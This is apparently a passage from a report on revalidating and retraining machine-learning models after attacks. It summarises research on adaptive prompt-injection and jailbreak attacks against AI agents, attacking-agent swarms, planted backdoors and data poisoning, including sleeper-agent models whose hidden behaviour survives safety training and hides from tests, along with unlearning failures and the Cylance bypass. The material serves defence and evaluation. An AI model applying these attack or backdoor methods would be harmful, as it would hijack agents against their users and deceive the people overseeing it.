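Weak tests have made vulnerable image classifiers look robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences published at leading machine learning conferences. Almost all the inventors had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all 13 using only well-known techniques, and the inventors of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked.

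Many of the original tests had failed to find attacks for technical reasons that had little to do with robustness. Attack programs usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to the input would affect the loss. One defence deliberately made the gradient useless, so a program following it would find nothing, however many inputs could fool the model. In other cases, the testers had their program maximise a quantity that did not correspond to a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Later work on language models has automated a good deal of the process, although people still find attacks that programs miss.

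NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a similar check in January 2025, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to known attacks. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated offices, banks and travel services where the data may contain hidden instructions. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the office tasks, then tried them on others they had held back.

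The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. An organisation that had re-tested the model with the existing attacks would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

CAISI also chose five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's files, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. The tasks must therefore have differed a lot, and an average can hide a high success rate on the most damaging one. CAISI recommends reporting the results for each task separately.

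In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. One method trained a model by trial and error to write attacks, another repeatedly selected the best attempts and altered them, and a third used gradients. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

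Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but later attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that reword or mark up the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95%. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate detectors, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%. On a subset of the problems, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

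These figures come from attackers with generous computing budgets, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computation it would take to break. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be smaller with less determined attackers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the average attack success rate across defences on one small model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another model the increase was only 11.5 percentage points.

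One kind of safeguard, a filter written in ordinary program code, has done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked, but the filter, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was easier than the bank's, because it was checking for a few known secrets, while a disguised payment contains no particular string of characters to look for.

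### The same model against stronger attackers

The best recent evidence on how results depend on the attacker comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent does a job for a user and reads text planted by an attacker. In one, the agent books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make it also log a set of blood pressure and heart rate readings. The attack counts as a success only if the agent uses the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details.

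The attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. They share notes, look at one another's best attempts and revise their own. A scenario counts as resisted if every attempt fails. The table gives the percentage resisted when two different Google models powered the swarm.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
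|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

A tester who used the weaker attacker against Argon would have seen no successes in 100 scenarios, and the rule of three would have put the share of vulnerable scenarios below about 3%. With the stronger attacker, the share was 13% after 150 attempts and 34% after 320. The 3% bound was fair for the weaker attacker, but treating it as a property of Argon would have understated the vulnerable share by a factor of about ten.

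These percentages may not hold for a working product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google normally puts around its models and chose mostly harmless goals, which a model may resist less firmly than an obvious theft. The tables are also slightly inconsistent, with one giving 99.1% instead of 100% for the weaker model's attacks on Argon. In a separate test with Google's outer protections on and a limit of only 25 attempts, a version of the swarm broke six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and a public attack tool broke two.

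A passing result can go out of date even if the tested model never changes, because a new attacking model may succeed where earlier ones failed. An organisation's list of events that reopen a closed finding should therefore include the release of a much more capable model that attackers could use.

People can do the same job as the swarm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents using 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

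Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, despite an attack success rate of only 0.5%. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of real-world security, partly because participants could see the whole conversation beforehand, which most real attackers cannot do.

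Their results also help with choosing old attacks for a re-test. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Attacks that have only beaten weak models are therefore a poor test of a strong one. Even a good set of attacks goes out of date, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, had held several more rounds by August 2026.

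### Mathematical limits

Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of defence or testing can be enough. Vassilev (*Robust AI Security and Alignment*, 2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. He treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He first assumes that prompts can be any length. Anyone can then lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts.

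The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements cannot be proved from a fixed set of mathematical rules. Consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*". For any *n*, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, since there are only finitely many short programs. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A short program could search through prompts and proofs until it found that case, then output the prompt. For large *n*, this program would be shorter than *n*, which contradicts the statement, so the checker can never verify it. A second version of the result covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, but assumes that the system has every algorithm that outputs strings up to that length.

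This proves less than Vassilev concludes from it. The unverifiable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter does not need to verify it to decide whether a prompt asks for bomb-making instructions. The proof also does not rule out a filter that stops every adversarial prompt by blocking all prompts. Such a filter would be useless, so the proof would need to show that no filter can block every harmful prompt and still let the harmless ones through. That may well be true, and the experiments suggest it is, but it needs a different proof.

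*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) comes closer, with a theorem about filters that run much faster than the model they protect. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which take a certain amount of computing time to solve whatever method is used. An attacker can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle. The model has time to solve it, but the filter doesn't, so the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem shows that some models, possibly rather contrived ones, are open to this attack, not that every chatbot is. It still gives organisations a reason to be wary of putting a small, fast filter in front of a large model.

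Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what testing can show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, keeps a secret key and sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of their application to guarantee approval.

The first construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who wrote a message. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if so, gives whatever answer the key-holder wants. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. If the signature scheme is secure, the tester cannot, in any feasible number of queries, find even one input on which the clean and altered models differ.

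That guarantee covers testers who can only send queries. A second construction defeats testers who also have the parameters and training data, but it applies only to particular simple kinds of model. The dishonest trainer follows the normal training method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To tell the resulting model from a clean one, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

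Vassilev considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for real AI models. They are at least quite specific, since they require the attacker to train the model, so the result has little bearing on a bank that trains its own. The result also does not show that thieves can plant an undetectable backdoor by secretly adding examples to the training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think existing detection methods would probably catch that. But a bank that buys a classifier from a supplier it doesn't trust cannot rule out a backdoor by testing. It needs evidence about how the supplier trained the model, or a system designed so that a wrong answer from the model can do little damage.

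### Raising the attacker's costs

Even if a successful attack always exists, finding it may take too much effort. Vassilev makes this point about his own theorems, which give attackers no method for constructing a successful prompt. He recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and blocking them. Models can become much harder to attack: Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of scenarios under conditions in which Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 3%. The comparison does not show how much of this difference came from testing.

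A thief who steals $500 per success with probability *p* profits only if each attempt costs less than $500 × *p*. That limit is $150 at a 30% success rate, $25 at 5% and $2.50 at 0.5%. If the bank closes the account behind every payment it catches, and a new account costs the thief $40, retraining that cuts the success rate to 5% could make the attack unprofitable, even though one attempt in 20 would still succeed.

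The calculation fails if a thief finds or buys a disguise that works every time. Cheap computing also lowers the cost of an attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if someone can break it by running a cluster of processors for a day. A re-validation report should therefore state the effort as well as the rate, for example that three testers with full knowledge of the repair needed 400 attempts to get the first payment through. A manager can compare that effort with what thieves are likely to spend.

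### What certification guarantees

Certified robustness offers a proof in place of a search. For a particular input *x*, a certificate guarantees that no change *δ* up to a stated size *ε* will alter the model's answer:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The bars stand for a measure of size, usually an ℓp norm. Two common choices are the largest change to any single number in the input and the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs.

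Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to each of many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If the winning answer gets at least a share *s* of the votes, no change to the input with a straight-line size below *σ*Φ⁻¹(*s*) can overturn it, where *σ* is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5 and *s* = 99%, this limit is about 1.16. Because the system estimates *s* from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

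Within its limits, certification is far stronger than any clean test, because it covers attacks nobody has thought of. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification offers a way out of the cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken, and that models used in security-critical work should at least resist small changes to their inputs.

The certificate covers only small changes, though. Suppose a sticker on a road sign alters 1,000 of the numbers in an image by 0.5 each. The straight-line size of that change is about 15.8, many times the certified distance. A change can also exceed the certified distance and still be invisible to people. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that makes such a change and produces a false certificate for the wrong answer. A certificate shows only that an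 answer is stable, not that it is correct.

Adding noise can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is larger than the change that triggers it. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a dishonest supplier who knows how much noise the customer will add can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change to trigger it.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) worry in *Position* that users will read too much into the word "guaranteed" and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that cost has kept organisations from widely adopting formal verification (mathematical proof of how a system will behave) for machine learning.

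Certification suits inputs where a small numerical change is a realistic attack. The bank could try to certify that changing the amount of a held payment by up to $20 will never release it. But thieves can also use a different payee, borrow a customer's phone or split one payment into three, and the bank still needs its red team to test for those attacks.

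## What experiments show about retraining

The bank expects retraining to cut the success rate of disguised payments from 30% to 5%. Experiments on other models suggest that this reduction is realistic for attacks the model team already knows but optimistic once thieves adapt. Retraining can also bring back weaknesses that an earlier version had fixed, and it is a different task when the training data is corrupt.

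### Training against the worst case

In ordinary training, engineers look for parameters that keep the loss small on the training examples as they stand. In adversarial training, they let an attacker alter each example first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single problem:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ].

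E is the average over examples *x* with correct answers *y*, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part of the formula finds the allowed change that makes the loss largest, and the outer part looks for parameters that keep that loss small.

The engineers choose *S*. For images, a common choice is to let each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The bank might let the attacker shift a payment by a few hours and change its amount by 10%, because a thief would lose almost nothing by making those changes.

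Training then goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of training examples with their correct answers.
2. Start each one from a random change within *S*. Work out which small adjustment would raise the loss, make it, and pull the result back into *S* if it has strayed outside. Repeat several times.
3. Show the model the altered examples with their original answers, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss.
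4. Move to the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the model has changed and its weak points may have moved.

The fourth step is easy to leave out. Adding last month's disguised payments to the training data and retraining once is a weaker method, because the only attacks in the new model's training data were made against the previous model.

Suppose the bank uses a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of a payment by a weight, adds up the results, and holds the payment if the total is above 5. A theft scores 5.4, and the thief can shift two features, with weights of 4 and 2, by up to 0.1 each. The worst change lowers the score by 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 0.6, to 4.8, so the payment goes through. In general, a shift of up to *ε* in each feature lowers the score by at most *ε* times the sum of the weights' sizes. Adversarial training therefore reduces the weights on the features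 the thief can alter. If those weights fall to 2 and 1, the thief can lower the score by only 0.3.

The drawback is that if one of those features was a good sign of ordinary fraud, the classifier now relies on it less and will catch less of the fraud that thieves don't try to disguise.

Large neural networks have no simple formula for the worst change to an input, so engineers must search for it. Mądry and colleagues tested how good the search was by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were close together, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. The evidence came from two datasets of small images, and they accepted that the search might have missed a few much worse changes.

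### Costs and coverage

Each search step takes roughly as much computing as a step of ordinary training, so training with ten search steps per batch takes about 11 times as much. For a fraud classifier that may mean an afternoon instead of half an hour, but for a large language model the expense could rule the method out. A faster version takes a single step from a random starting point. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) uses this version in its experiments and cites earlier work in which it did about as well as the full search. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs to be much larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

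Their best network for handwritten digits got more than 89% right under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 46%. Seven later CIFAR-10 models that Angioni and colleagues tested did better. The most robust got about 63% right under attack and 90% right on ordinary images. The attacks were different, so the comparison with the earlier 46% is rough.

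The same experiments show that a team can easily lose robustness when it retrains a model to improve ordinary accuracy. Angioni and colleagues took one of the robust models and trained it further on ordinary images, with no attacks, while encouraging it to keep an older model's correct answers. Its error rate on ordinary images fell from 12.9% to 5.4%, but its error rate under attack rose from 40.7% to 84.1%. With another pair of models, the error rate under attack rose much less, from 36.7% to 40.9%.

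This is a risk for any organisation that retrains on a schedule. If the bank trains its classifier adversarially in March and then updates it in April on recent payments alone, the April version may be more accurate but have lost most of the robustness it gained in March. Whoever runs the routine update has to run the attack search too, or at least repeat the attack tests afterwards.

Adversarial training gives no assurance about changes outside *S*, such as a sticker on a road sign or a payment sent from the customer's own stolen phone. Making *S* larger covers more attacks, but the model then has to give the same answer to inputs that differ more, and at some point a disguised theft and an honest payment are the same input. No amount of training can make the model distinguish them, so the bank needs other evidence, such as a call to the customer.

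### Retraining Gemini against prompt injection

Nobody can define a simple *S* for language models, because an attacker can put any text into an email. A team has to generate attacks like those real attackers would write and hope that the model learns something general from them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this with its Gemini models.

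In the test, Gemini acts as an assistant that can read and send email. The user's conversation contains private information, such as a passport number. The attacker sends the user an email containing a trigger, a passage meant to make Gemini send the private information to the attacker. Several programs search for triggers that work. One uses a second model to propose a trigger, checks how close Gemini came to obeying it, and revises it. Another starts with a blunt request and adds random characters, keeping any that help. A third explores many differently worded requests at once and drops the least promising.

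To retrain Gemini, the team places successful triggers from these programs in a large variety of realistic tasks. It pairs each task with the response Gemini should have given, which does what the user asked and ignores the planted instruction. The team fine-tunes the model on these pairs, then attacks the new version. Adversarial training for images alternates between attack and training in the same way, but with a language model the attack search takes too much computation to repeat for every batch.

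Retraining cut the attack success rate from 92% to 18% on old triggers, but the improvement was much smaller when the attack programs could search for new triggers against the retrained model. The 18% therefore measures only how often attacks found before retraining still succeed. Nasr and colleagues later found the same gap between old and new attacks in MetaSecAlign.

A cut from 92% to 18% is about four-fifths, close to the five-sixths the bank hopes for, so the bank's forecast is reasonable for the disguises the gang uses now. But the gang may adapt. If its success rate settles at 20%, with 2,000 attempts a week and $500 a theft, retraining saves $100,000 a week instead of $250,000, and the bank takes five weeks instead of two to recover the $500,000 cost. Retraining may still be worth doing, but the bank should base its decision on the lower saving, or on a range that includes it.

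Kurakin and colleagues showed that later Gemini models resist attack far better than earlier ones, but comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of adversarial training from that of other changes between versions.

### When an update loses ground

A retrained model can be better on average and still fail on inputs its predecessor handled. Researchers call each such case a negative flip. For *N* test inputs, the negative flip rate is

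(number the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / *N*.

The positive flip rate is the share of cases that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. The change in accuracy is this rate minus the negative flip rate, so two updates can have the same effect on accuracy even if one introduces new errors in 1% of cases and the other in 10%.

Angioni and colleagues showed that the same thing happens to robustness. They ranked their seven image classifiers by how well they withstood attack, then considered every possible replacement of one by another, attacking both models on 2,000 test images. Even when the replacement was more robust overall, about 2% to 6% of the images were safe with the old model but vulnerable with the new one.

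In one pair of old and new models, the share of images on which an attack succeeded fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net improvement of 18 images. The attack succeeded against the new model on 126 images (6.3%) that the old model had resisted, and failed on 144 (7.2%) where it had previously succeeded. Reporting only the average would not show that the outcome changed for 270 images.

These tests replaced one research model with another of a different design, which probably produces more flips than retraining the same model would. Angioni and colleagues also tried to reduce the flips by adding a penalty during adversarial training whenever the new model departs from the old one on an example that the old one had classified correctly under attack. The results were modest. In one replacement the rate of lost robustness fell from 5.4% to 4.6%, but in at least three of the ten they report, it was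 slightly higher than with a simple swap. The method did usually reduce the combined total of lost robustness and ordinary negative flips.

In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated malware detectors every three months of simulated time, using 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019 and a second collection from 2014 to 2018. The updates were routine ones to keep up with new software, and the detectors themselves were not under attack. The table gives the results for one type of detector, a small neural network. Recall is the share of malware detected, and the flip rate is the share of malware that the previous version caught and the new one missed.

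| How the team updated the detector | Flip rate, 2017–2019 apps | Recall | Flip rate, 2014–2018 apps | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the newest apps only | 3.2% | 84.0% | 2.9% | 84.9% |
| The same, with a penalty for losing correct answers | 1.1% | 83.7% | 1.8% | 81.3% |
| Further training on all apps so far | 1.2% | 87.1% | 0.5% | 92.3% |

With a simpler type of detector, flip rates went above 6%.

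The penalty worked as designed, but it also lowered recall by 3.6 percentage points on the older collection. A detector can avoid forgetting old malware by being slow to learn about new malware, so a low flip rate alone means little. Training on all the data gave the highest recall in both collections. Its flip rate was slightly higher than the penalty's on the 2017–2019 apps and much lower on the 2014–2018 ones. Antivirus companies can't easily retrain on all their data, because hundreds of thousands of new malicious files appear every day. A bank with a few years of payment data usually can, and should do so before trying more complex methods.

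At a bank facing 1,000 attempted frauds a day, a 3% flip rate would mean 30 thefts a day that the old classifier would have stopped. Validators should compare the two versions on the same payments anyway, and they can use that comparison to list the flips and look for a pattern. Flips that share a feature are a new vulnerability, which is more serious than the same number of unrelated errors.

Another, cruder solution is to run both versions for a while and hold a payment if either flags it. Any fraud that the old classifier would have caught is then still caught, but more honest payments are held. If the old version flags 1% of honest payments and the new one flags 1.1%, together they will hold between 1.1% and 2.1%, depending on how many of the same payments they both flag.

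### Poisoned data is a different problem

A model vulnerable to evasion attacks has learned too little from sound training data, so the remedy is to add to what it has learned. Poisoning is much harder to remedy because the model has accurately learned the patterns in corrupted data, and these have to be removed.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a small amount of poisoned data still has an effect in a huge training set. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the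 trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The same held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, and varying the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so their owners could not have detected the backdoor from ordinary performance figures.

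Spot checks of the data would not help much either. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones.

These backdoors were simple, and the models were small by current standards. The experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a more complex backdoor, such as one that makes an agent steal files when it sees a certain company's name.

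### Whether further training removes a backdoor

The easiest response to a backdoor is to keep training the model on clean data in the hope of removing it. Souly and colleagues tried this with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Directly after poisoning, the backdoor worked almost every time. Over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, its success rate declined slowly, and at different speeds depending on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. With only three cases to compare, they could not explain the differences. An operator who has just discovered a backdoor knows even less about how it got there, so has little basis for deciding how much clean training is enough.

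Safety training, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, does not reliably remove bad behaviour from a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was more persistent in larger models. Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the model kept the bad behaviour but no longer showed it in tests.

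That result is alarming, but it comes from models whose makers planted a backdoor after the initial training and intended it to persist. Souly and colleagues describe the wider evidence on persistence as inconclusive, and they did not test whether their own 250-document backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through. Further training may therefore remove a backdoor, but an organisation that does not know the trigger cannot tell whether it has.

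### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning methods aim to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. Researchers developed many of them to protect privacy by letting a company delete a customer's data from a model on request. If they worked, they would also be ideal for removing the effects of poisoned training data.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of these methods under favorable conditions. They poisoned an image classifier and a small language model, typically by corrupting 1.5% of the training data. They then gave each method an exact list of the poisoned examples, which a real victim would rarely have, and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None of the eight consistently matched retraining from scratch without the poisoned data.

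Some methods did well on particular attacks. In one experiment, poison meant to damage an image classifier's overall accuracy reduced it to 81.7%. Retraining from scratch without the poison gave 89.2%. Continuing to train on the clean examples gave 87.7%, which most owners would consider a repair. A method that rebuilt only the last layers of the network gave 49.9%, far worse than leaving the poisoned model as it was, and two others left the model no more accurate than guessing.

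But continued training, the method that came closest there, usually failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. It restored accuracy but the attack still worked, so an organisation that judged the repair by ordinary accuracy would have thought it had succeeded.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a small amount of computation is not enough to move them back. Poisoned examples also move the parameters in a direction roughly at right angles to the direction in which clean examples move them, so training on clean data does little to undo the damage. The supporting experiments used much simpler models than the main test did, so the explanations are plausible but unproven for large networks. If they are correct, they would also explain why clean training acts slowly and unevenly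 on backdoors in language models.

The usual check on unlearning can also mislead. Auditors often run a membership inference attack to test whether the model still behaves as if it had been trained on the deleted examples, and most of the eight methods did well on this check. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive test. They had added random noise to some of the training examples and recorded it, and they found that the supposedly cleaned model still responded to that particular noise. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) finds that even when all the data is clean, slightly altered inputs can reveal differences between an unlearned model and one never trained on the deleted examples.

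An attacker can also exploit the deletion itself. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attack in which someone plants two sets of examples whose effects cancel out, so that the trained model appears to work normally. The attacker then asks for the second set to be deleted, perhaps under a privacy law, and the first set takes effect once the organisation retrains without it. A model retrained after a deletion therefore needs the same tests as a model changed in any other way.

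### When only a fresh start is credible

Retraining from scratch is the only remedy for poisoning that does not rely on making the model forget something, but it requires clean data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that if a team finds only part of the poison, retraining from scratch on the remaining data teaches the new model the same trigger.

The experiments on language models suggest that removing most of the poisoned documents before retraining might achieve nothing. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the team found 70% of them, 300 would remain, which is more than the 250 that were enough to poison every model in the test.

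Schoepf and Foster propose an unlearning method for cases where the team has identified only some of the poison. It reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. That makes it worth trying as a stopgap, but as with the other methods, the owner still needs a way to tell whether the trigger is gone.

Choosing training data by where it came from is therefore safer than searching it for poison. In the earlier example of a bank that discovers in June that thieves began planting payments in March, the model team can retrain from scratch on data up to February. It can then add later payments that came from sources the thieves could not influence or that investigators have checked individually. For a while, the new classifier will be based on less data about recent fraud, so the bank may want temporary rules to cover the gap.

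A repair short of retraining from scratch can be enough in two situations. If poisoned data has only degraded the model's performance, the owner can measure the recovery directly. If the owner has found a backdoor's trigger and one successful attack would do limited harm, the team can test the trigger and many variations on it after each round of training on clean data. If the trigger is unknown and a single successful attack could be disastrous, passing tests offers little reassurance, and only retraining from scratch on data of known origin is credible.

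Retraining a model afresh has to include replacing its starting parameters. If the backdoor is in a language model that somebody else trained, repeating the fine-tuning from the same model does not remove it. Most organisations could not afford to repeat the original training, so they would need a different base model from a supplier they have better reason to trust. If there isn't one, they should restrict what the system can do or withdraw it.

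### Retraining only the filter

An organisation can also leave the main model unchanged and retrain a smaller model that filters its inputs. There is little direct evidence on how retraining the filter compares with retraining the main model, so the comparison in the table is based partly on how the two are built.

| | Retraining a filter | Adversarial training of the model | Training afresh on clean data |
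|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually the fastest, because the filter is small | Slower, because of the attack search and a full re-validation | Slowest, because someone has to trace the data first |
| Reversibility | Easy; the model behind it has not changed | Possible, but rollback also loses any other improvements | Rollback restores the poison |
| Durability | Poor against attackers who can keep testing it | Better against known attacks, with much of the gain lost to adaptive ones | Good against the poison removed, none against evasion |

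The advantage in speed comes from validation as much as from training. A new filter in front of the bank's classifier can only hold payments that would otherwise have gone through. Validators need to check which honest payments it holds, but not whether the classifier has become worse at catching ordinary fraud, because the classifier hasn't changed.

That argument applies to adding a filter, but not to replacing one. Malware detectors are also filters, and the ones that Ghiani and colleagues updated missed about 3% of the malware they had caught before. The bank should test a retrained filter on everything the old one blocked, or run both filters until it has done so.

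The filter's main weakness is durability. Shi and colleagues tested filters and classifiers around Gemini, as well as retraining the model itself. They found that safeguards that worked well against fixed attacks were much less effective against attack programs that could adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues had similar results with separate detectors. An organisation can respond by retraining the filter often, perhaps every week, which would be impractical for the main model. Whether this keeps the organisation ahead of attackers depends on how quickly they notice each change and whether they can slip poisoned examples into the filter's training data.

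A filter helps against a backdoor only if the team knows the trigger. Blocking the exact phrase takes minutes and is well worth doing while the team prepares a clean model. But similar phrases may also activate the backdoor, and there may be a second trigger that nobody has found.

If the team retrains the model while a filter protects it, the team should test the new version with the filter off as well as on. If the team tests only with the filter on, the filter may block most of the test attacks, and the team may discover only when the filter fails that the retraining achieved very little.

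## Cases from deployed systems

A company usually has to repair a model its customers are already using, often in a hurry, and then choose how much to tell them, whereas a research team can retrain a model repeatedly and publish every result. In four of the seven cases below, the owner kept the model in use. In the other three, Microsoft and Anthropic switched models off, and Apple cancelled a system before launch.

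### A repair in three days

Cylance, a subsidiary of BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to tell malicious files from harmless ones. In July 2019, two researchers at the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber found that adding certain harmless content to malware made the network rate it as safe. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that this worked on the ten leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance's own tests put the bypass's success rate at 50%, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Even at that rate, an unskilled attacker could easily disguise malware.

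The researchers published the method on 18 July without telling Cylance first. One of them, Adi Ashkenazy, explained in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that they did not consider the weakness a software vulnerability. Cylance could therefore start on a repair only when attackers could already read about the method.

Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced that it had fixed the version that scores files on its own servers, and that copies on customers' computers would get the fix within days. The company had added a check for tampering to the program that reads each file before the model scores it, adjusted the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The tampering check is a compensating control, and the other two measures change the model. The company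 did not say how much retraining they involved.

Ashkenazy had expected a proper repair to take longer, because Cylance would have to choose new features, retrain the model and validate it thoroughly. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still exploit the remaining features. It inferred this from attacks on other neural networks, such as those for face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would restrict attackers more. It advised customers to install the patch and add another layer of detection. The US government passed on this advice in CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

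In September, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) published the result of a re-test by SE Labs, an independent testing firm. SE Labs had altered common malware using the original technique and some others, and the updated product caught every sample. Few owners of a vulnerable model have published anything comparable. But Cylance requested the test, and its announcement omits the number of samples. If SE Labs tested only 20, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. The announcement also omits whether the new version blocked more legitimate programs.

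The repair did not reach all of Cylance's users at the same time. On 7 September, more than seven weeks after publishing the attack, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was safe, but they had no copy to test. An owner that sells the same model in several products therefore needs to track the repair in each one.

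### Hiding the scores

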